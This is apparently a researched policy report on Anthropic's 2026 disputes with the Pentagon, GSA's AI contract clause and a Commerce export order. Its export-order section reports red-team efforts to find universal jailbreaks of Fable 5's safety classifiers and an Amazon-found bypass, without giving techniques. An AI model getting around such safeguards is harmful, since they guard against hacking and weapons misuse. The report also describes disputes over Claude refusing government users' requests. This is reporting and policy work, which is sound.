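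According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Katsas cited as evidence occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin had examined similar evidence and drawn the opposite conclusion, noting that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Those facts matter if the law is about malice, but even an innocent refusal counts if the law is about whether the product does what the Pentagon wants.

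Anthropic's strongest technical point was that it has no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company trains each new version of Claude, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He also said Hegseth did not have to look for a milder measure that would separate safe uses of Claude from risky ones. Katsas reasoned that examining every use by every major contractor would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty, so the secretary could make "a clean break".

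Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

Katsas held that any mistake over notice had done no harm. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could not show an earlier hearing would have helped, because it had already tried and failed to change Hegseth's mind. This is the weakest part of the ruling. Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" before his staff wrote the justification, and an official who has publicly committed himself is harder to persuade. The reasoning also lets officials skip the notice, hold a hearing afterwards and fix the mistake by rejecting the supplier's objections.

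Henderson read FASCSA more narrowly. In the statute, "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she concluded that the word covers only acts that are deliberately subversive and deceptive. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The statutory text partly supports both sides. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", while the later law refers to "any person", which supports Katsas's view that a supplier need not be hostile. But his reading of "manipulate" has odd results. A program designed to stop working when its licence expires also denies a function. If that is a supply chain risk, almost any software supplier could qualify, and the secretary's judgment would be its main protection from exclusion.

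### Where the rulings conflict

| Question | Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk? | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Anyone's manipulation of a product that may deny its function, including through open restrictions |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes, in effect, because the supplier must be a potential saboteur | No |
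| Did officials punish speech? | Yes, they punished public criticism of the Pentagon's position | No, they acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| How far do judges defer? | They defer on security, but officials must have a concrete reason to suspect sabotage | The president and the secretary decide how to balance the risks |

Both courts can be right about risk and motive, because they were interpreting different statutes. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The rulings do conflict on speech, where both courts applied the First Amendment to the same officials and events.

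There is good evidence on each side. Hegseth's first threat to impose the designation supports Katsas, because he made it depend on whether Anthropic accepted the contract term. But Amodei had by then already made his case in an essay and a newspaper interview, and it supports Lin that both Hegseth and Michael cited Anthropic's public statements when they justified the measures.

The judges also considered different speech. Katsas considered whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for wanting more AI regulation, while Lin considered whether officials had punished it for publicly criticising their demand. Officials could have done the second without the first. Lin was also reviewing harsher measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it doesn't explain a boycott well.

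### What Anthropic may sell while both rulings stand

The FASCSA exclusion bars Anthropic from supplying Claude for the Pentagon's information systems, directly or through a contractor. Lin's ruling does not lift that ban, because the exclusion applies independently of it.

Anthropic may sell to civilian agencies, though none of them has to buy. It may also sell to private companies, including defence contractors, for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Lin ruled in favour of four bodies that Anthropic conceded had not carried out the ban, so her judgment does not protect Anthropic from them: the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Endowment for the Arts and the Executive Office of the President.

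The boundary is unclear when a contractor uses Claude on something, such as code, that later becomes part of a military product. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on such cases, and the D.C. Circuit spared the Pentagon from having to resolve them by approving a clean break. Some contractors may decide that the distinction is not worth the trouble. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

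### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its active judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, wrongly excused the missing notice under FASCSA, denied the company due process and overlooked direct evidence of retaliation. On due process, Anthropic says it received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".

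A recent precedent supports the arguments about notice. On 18 August, the D.C. Circuit ruled in favour of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company without proper notice. As Lin pointed out, the judges refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Katsas's answer on harm is hard to reconcile with that refusal, although Anthropic did get a hearing afterwards. But winning on notice alone might not help Anthropic much. In *Hesai*, the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, so Anthropic could win in the same way and remain excluded while the Pentagon repeated the procedure.

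The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are not many, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

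In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction on 2 April, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's final ruling in August, the government said it would appeal that ruling too, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Public reports do not confirm that it has done so.

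### The price of refusing a term

The two rulings set a rough limit on how far the government can punish another supplier that refuses its demands. The Pentagon can stop buying the supplier's product and bar contractors from using it in their military work, even if the supplier has acted in good faith. Under Lin's ruling, officials cannot retaliate for a supplier's criticism by extending the punishment to the rest of the government or to private business.

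Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. This forecast came from an interested party and included measures that Lin has since blocked, so the surviving exclusion should cost Anthropic less. But a smaller company that sells mainly to the military could lose most of its business from a FASCSA exclusion alone.

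Lin's ruling may also protect the next supplier less than it protected Anthropic. She had unusually direct evidence because the president and Hegseth announced their reasons on social media. A more careful secretary could rely on FASCSA alone, limit his explanation to the contract term and face review only in the D.C. Circuit. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

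Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Keeping a dispute private might avoid provoking officials, but it would not remove the legal risk, because the majority treated the refusal itself as sufficient. A supplier that refuses privately would also have little evidence for a retaliation claim.

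The consequences of insisting on a restriction are also hard to predict. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, is not neutral, since it had filed a brief for Anthropic, but its complaint follows from the majority's reasoning. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so any developer that insists on a restriction the Pentagon dislikes could fit the definition. The secretary largely decides whether the Pentagon then compromises, buys elsewhere or excludes the company. That weakens policy credibility, because a supplier can read the law, negotiate honestly and still not know which response to expect.

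## How the Pentagon dispute changed government AI contracting

Hours after the government banned Claude on 27 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. He said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. Anthropic had just lost its own deal over much the same limits. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* called this contrast perplexing, but the wording of OpenAI's contract partly explains it.

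### OpenAI's limits compared with Anthropic's

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clauses. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. The exceptions mostly refer to existing law or Pentagon policy.

Under the weapons clause, the models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids nothing if no rule requires human control. Democratic Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law bans the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main restraint is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic had wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons regardless of what the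 directive said.

OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. The requirement to test autonomous systems cites the directive by date (25 January 2023), but the wording on human control gives no date, so the Pentagon could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

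The surveillance clause was initially even weaker. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only in line with a list of existing laws. It did not cover the warrantless purchases of personal data that Amodei had complained about. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* said OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance appeared "misleading at best".

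On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to their agreement that bars the models from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. According to O'Brien and Toropin, Altman conceded that he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

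The amendment addresses the practice Amodei had warned about and, as written, brings OpenAI close to Anthropic's position on surveillance, but two gaps remain. An analyst who searches a bulk dataset for foreign targets and also finds Americans may not be tracking them "deliberately". Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's AI contracts allow this kind of incidental surveillance. The new language also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which lets the Pentagon argue that the ban goes no further than the law does.

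Outsiders cannot check how the limits work in practice, and The Intercept (2026) advised readers not to expect proof that they hold. OpenAI says it can check for itself because it supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters on them, and keeps engineers with security clearances involved. Anthropic had no such means of enforcing its policy.

OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need the model on board. This is true of a drone that has to operate without a radio link, but the argument is less convincing for a system that selects targets in a data centre and sends them to a weapon elsewhere.

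The Pentagon said it feared a supplier that could interfere with a model during operations, yet OpenAI can update its filters while the military is using its model. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Its filters might also count as a risk under the D.C. Circuit's later ruling, which covers even restrictions that a supplier imposes openly.

The best explanation may be a difference in who appeared to be setting the limits. Altman said that the Pentagon "agrees with these principles, reflects them in law and policy". Anthropic presented its limits as its own, to be kept even where the law was silent. If the Pentagon's objection was to vendors in the chain of command, it could sign a contract whose limits were presented as already part of its own policy without dropping that objection. Officials may also have preferred a company they were not quarrelling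 with in public.

OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach the same deal. It told the government that it opposed the supply chain risk designation and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer.

### xAI, Google and the agreements of May 2026

Elon Musk's xAI had reached its own agreement before the ban. Warren's letter cites a 23 February report that the Pentagon would use xAI's Grok model in classified systems. Google followed with an agreement that allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report reprinted in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

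On 1 May, nine weeks after the ban, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the startup Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Several of these companies are better known for chips or computing power than for frontier models, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. DW noted that the Pentagon had left out Anthropic.

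The Pentagon said the agreements were for "lawful operational use" but disclosed almost nothing else about the terms. The missing text matters because a contract can grant all lawful uses and still contain exceptions, as OpenAI's case shows. Warren asked for the full language of all eight agreements by 20 July. She wanted to know whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. For companies other than OpenAI, the public evidence shows only that they accepted the general permission, not whether their agreements added any limits.

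The agreements also strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position. Anthropic had some leverage while Claude was the only model on the classified cloud. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can refuse one company's conditions and buy elsewhere. The Pentagon described this as avoiding "vendor lock". Warren cited a *New York Times* report that officials also hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. The two motives are hard to separate because a sensible buyer would want several suppliers anyway.

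Signing agreements does not prove the new systems work as well as Claude did. The Pentagon cited usage as evidence of success, saying more than 1.3 million of its employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Warren objected that these figures measure only how much people use AI, not whether its answers are accurate enough for military work.

### From military contracts to civilian ones

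Hegseth's January instruction applied only to the military. On 6 March, a week after the ban, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed similar terms for the AI it buys on behalf of other agencies. The proposal also included an older condition on how models behave.

That condition came from President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) summarises the principles of the order and the White House budget office's implementing guidance as "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Unlike "all lawful uses", which concerns what the customer may do with a model, the order concerns what the model says. In one respect it intrudes further on the developer, because complying may affect how a company trains its models.

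The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required suppliers to grant an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" for "any lawful Government purpose". The licence would end with the contract, but the supplier could not withdraw it before then. The draft also barred a system from refusing a request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies".

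This rule went beyond the contract term that Anthropic had rejected, because it directly governed the product's behaviour. It did not require a company to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that training produces. A supplier would therefore have had to switch off filters that enforced its own policies, but could have kept the refusals a model had learned in training. The rule would have been difficult to enforce, because users cannot easily tell whether a filter or the model's training caused a given refusal.

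The draft would also have made contractors responsible for AI developers that had no contract with the government. An office-services company that used a commercial model on a GSA contract would have had to ensure that the model's developer followed the clause. The only exception was that an agency and its supplier could agree to revise the licence for a particular order. An agency could have accepted a developer's limits this way, but the developer would have had to negotiate the exception for each order.

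The draft's neutrality rules required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to keep their models nonpartisan, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas". GSA could test a model with its own benchmarks and keep them secret. A supplier that lost its contract for breaking these rules would owe reasonable decommissioning costs.

A government may reasonably want an assistant that gives accurate answers and does not campaign. But people disagree about what a neutral answer to a political question looks like, and GSA reserved the right to judge models on any "other factors" it chose, so a supplier could not know in advance whether its model would pass.

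### How GSA changed the clause

Companies and advocacy groups quickly objected to the draft. ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about the proposed changes, including the irrevocable licence. Contractors also criticised the ban on foreign AI components, which covered even open-source parts and published research. GSA extended the comment period and published a new draft on 17 June. The official notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August.

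GSA's June draft dropped both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The government could use a model only for the work defined in the contract and demand only commercially available features. GSA also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a requirement to use American models as far as possible.

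However, the neutrality rule became stricter. Suppliers now had to "ensure" compliance, so they could no longer excuse a biased answer by pointing to the AI developer's ordinary practices. The draft also listed the ways a company might introduce bias, including its choice of training data and its fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts a finished model).

PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but warned that some duties were unworkable for open-weight developers. A company that lets anyone download its model may not know that a contractor is using it for the government. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

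GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that it can apply without formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes, none of which restored the March licence or the ban on refusals. The clause took effect on 19 October and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule, which would involve another round of comments.

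| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted government use | Any lawful purpose | Work defined in the contract | No change reported |
| Refusals based on the supplier's policies | Banned | Ban removed | No change reported |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Supplier must ensure compliance | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers factual and objective |
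| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

Companies gained several other concessions. The clause no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only internally, and it binds subcontractors only if they handle government data, as Nvidia had urged. GSA also capped decommissioning costs at 25 percent of the affected order. It exempted open models used as subcontracted components from the foreign-control rules, but only if the developer publishes the training code and data as well as the weights.

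However, GSA kept considerable power over suppliers. It can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend a model without waiting for a problem or giving the supplier a chance to fix one. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, which can include a developer's usage limits. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) found that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

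The "all lawful uses" term spread through the Pentagon's contracts but did not become the general rule for civilian agencies, probably partly because GSA published its wording and asked for objections. Many companies objected at once, so none had to oppose the government alone, whereas Anthropic had objected to the Pentagon's term as a single supplier facing a deadline. GSA also gave up less by retreating than the Pentagon would have, because civilian agencies mostly want help with office work, which developers' usage policies seldom forbid.

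### Which customers left and which stayed

Microsoft kept Claude for work outside defence. Lockheed Martin planned to replace it and expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single model vendor for any part of its work. A contractor in that position loses little by dropping Claude and would find it harder to argue with the Pentagon, which makes a designation more dangerous for the developer.

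Anthropic's court forecast of lost revenue does not measure what it actually lost. The consumer response went in its favour. Anthropic said more than a million people signed up for Claude each day in the first week of March. Claude passed ChatGPT and Gemini to become the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. O'Brien and Toropin attributed the surge to people siding with Anthropic's moral stance, though a week of front-page coverage probably also brought in curious users. The sign-up figure comes from Anthropic and does not show how many people paid or kept using Claude. The surge suggests that a public quarrel with the Pentagon can attract users, but it is unclear whether they made up for the customers Anthropic lost.

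Some early predictions were much gloomier. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*, Usama Fayyad, who leads the university's AI and data strategy, warned of a "huge cratering" of Anthropic's business with other companies while the dispute lasted. Six months later, in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, said companies might still avoid Anthropic for fear of becoming the administration's next target. This fear is hard to measure because customers who choose another supplier need not explain why. But if it were widespread, federal agencies should have been among the most cautious customers, and several of them resumed buying Claude within months.

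### Federal agencies and research

The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. After the ban, the department's Food and Drug Administration began moving its staff chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Google's Gemini. Elsa's users include the staff who review medicines and medical devices.

Switching from one capable model to another still disrupts scientific work. Staff have to check that the new model handles their documents correctly, and results that depended on the old model become harder to reproduce. This is less disruptive than losing AI altogether, and a rival with a comparable model was ready to take over.

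In October 2026, however, the department announced that it would give Anthropic an interim contract without competition because only Claude could meet its needs. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reported that those needs included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, questioned the justification because it described fairly general chatbot services. She thought the department had become dependent on Claude and wanted to avoid the trouble of switching.

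If Tillipman is right, agencies mostly lost time and effort to the ban, because other models could do the same work. The department's own account implies a more serious loss for any office that had to give up Claude. The Elsa switch supports Tillipman's view, but a planned switch does not show that the replacement performed equally well.

Other agencies kept buying Claude. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, after Judge Lin's March injunction blocked the government-wide ban. The top IT official at the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, said that "everybody wants" Claude.

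Senior officials publicly contradicted one another. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day, Emil Michael posted that the company was "still a designated supply chain risk" at the Pentagon and in the defence industry. A week later, Anthropic's new head of public sector business announced that its government platform offered the Fable 5.1 model, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

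GSA, which had suspended Claude on the day of the ban, signed an expanded agreement with Anthropic in October. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reported that agencies would get 40 percent off and pay for what they used, with no minimum purchase. Demand at the earlier promotional price of one dollar is weak evidence of how much agencies value Claude, and demand under the new agreement will be a better test. The agreement already shows that the wider boycott announced in February had collapsed outside the Pentagon.

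### Whether the dispute deters companies from defence work

Many critics predicted that punishing Anthropic would drive technology companies away from the military. Former defence and national security officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, wrote to lawmakers that the designation set "a dangerous precedent". Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, said it could make it harder for the military to acquire the best technology. Fayyad expected "everyone" to be too afraid to act.

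The large suppliers kept signing agreements with the Pentagon. OpenAI signed within hours, and eight companies had classified-network agreements by 1 May. They included Reflection, a young company with little to fall back on if the Pentagon turned against it.

The signings are good evidence that AI companies did not generally abandon defence work, but they do not show that the punishment had no effect. Excluding Anthropic created a valuable opening for its rivals, who might have signed even if they now considered the Pentagon a riskier customer. AI companies also had strong reasons to sell to the Pentagon before the dispute, as Bowne's earlier survey found. A list of companies that signed also leaves out any that stayed away.

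Deterrence may instead affect what companies ask for. In the Northeastern article, Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management, predicted that contract terms would become less negotiable and that companies might hesitate to develop ethical guardrails. Her first prediction was only partly right. The Pentagon got its general permission from its new suppliers, but OpenAI won a stronger surveillance clause after signing, and civilian contractors persuaded GSA to abandon the licence they disliked most.

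There is less evidence on her second prediction. OpenAI kept its safety filters, which suggests that a company can still protect its models if it avoids a public confrontation over who has final authority. This is harder for a company whose model runs on the Pentagon's own machines, because it cannot run filters there and has to rely on the contract.

The Pentagon has better evidence than anyone outside it of how the dispute affected other AI companies. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had begun talks with any that ended without an agreement, and why those talks failed. If some companies ended talks over the "all lawful uses" term, or dropped a request for limits after seeing what happened to Anthropic, the negotiating records would show a deterrent effect that can't be seen in the list of signed agreements.

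## The June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, the Commerce Department restricted who could use the company's two newest models. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it took Fable 5 offline for everyone for 18 days.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. At the launch, Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. It released Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, selected organisations that use such models to find and repair flaws in important software. It released Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. The classifiers passed most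 questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get past the classifiers and unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

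A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Trust was already low because of how access to an earlier version of Mythos had been handled. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

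The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. The White House then asked the NSA to help review the problem. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails.

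On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor. Shortly after 5 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

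### Anthropic's foreign staff

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whether they worked in the United States or abroad. Staff with green cards were exempt because US export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign. Rumours spread that the order had locked out Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at the company, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* pointed out that he holds a green card.

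Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that controls on foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He thought that over a longer period such controls would make it very difficult for American AI companies to recruit foreign talent.

Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic's foreign staff had to wait four more days before they could lawfully use Fable 5.

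### The withdrawal and Anthropic's undertakings

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials in Washington on 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes Amodei as then taking a hands-off role while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials. People familiar with the talks said this reduced the friction. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

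The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in Lutnick's withdrawal letter. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic will give government evaluators early access to new models that materially advance the frontier in an area relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that evaluators can test both before a broad release. Anthropic will also notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

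The company began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to obtain.

Much of this extended existing work, as Anthropic had been testing models with the government before release for nearly two years. The main change to the product was a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which change or assurance had persuaded officials.

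Commerce reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. A change of circumstances could easily include another jailbreak, which Anthropic says it expects.

### The powers Commerce used

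Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a given export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation normally involves. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national.

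Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

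Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for the fear about foreign intelligence services. But section 744.22 applies to particular countries, and the firm says there is no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, as Lutnick's letter did.

Four members of the House, two from each party, also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They raised the question in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). He said that is-informed letters do not need the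 sign-off that ordinary licence decisions do. That may be right for section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it does not settle what section 4817 requires.

### Why remote access was a departure

Even a valid licence requirement applies only if there is an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Claude user receives neither controlled technology nor source code, because the model's weights stay on a server, which processes the user's request and sends back an answer.

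In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that giving someone remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under the export laws. The bill suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

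Commerce could answer that enough access to a model amounts to handing it over, since someone can train a rival on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, called distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter more for an AI model.

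Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify, because the rules cover information needed to develop certain restricted items. This argument avoids the problem that users don't receive the model's weights, because they do receive its answers. It would justify a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.

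The legal case for the order was strongest for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. Anthropic needed these employees for the repair. The legal case for restricting ordinary customers was much weaker.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Later analyses raised more doubts. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

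### Legion LegalTech v. United States

An Anthropic customer sued the government before Anthropic did. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, filed suit in federal court in Washington. It had built its platform around Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the model's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

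Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and there is no public report of a ruling in the case. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a withdrawn order, although they sometimes continue if the government could easily repeat its action. Legion could have argued for this exception because Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the licence. Without a ruling, it remains unsettled whether remote access is an export, and Commerce can make the same claim against another developer.

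### How serious the flaw was

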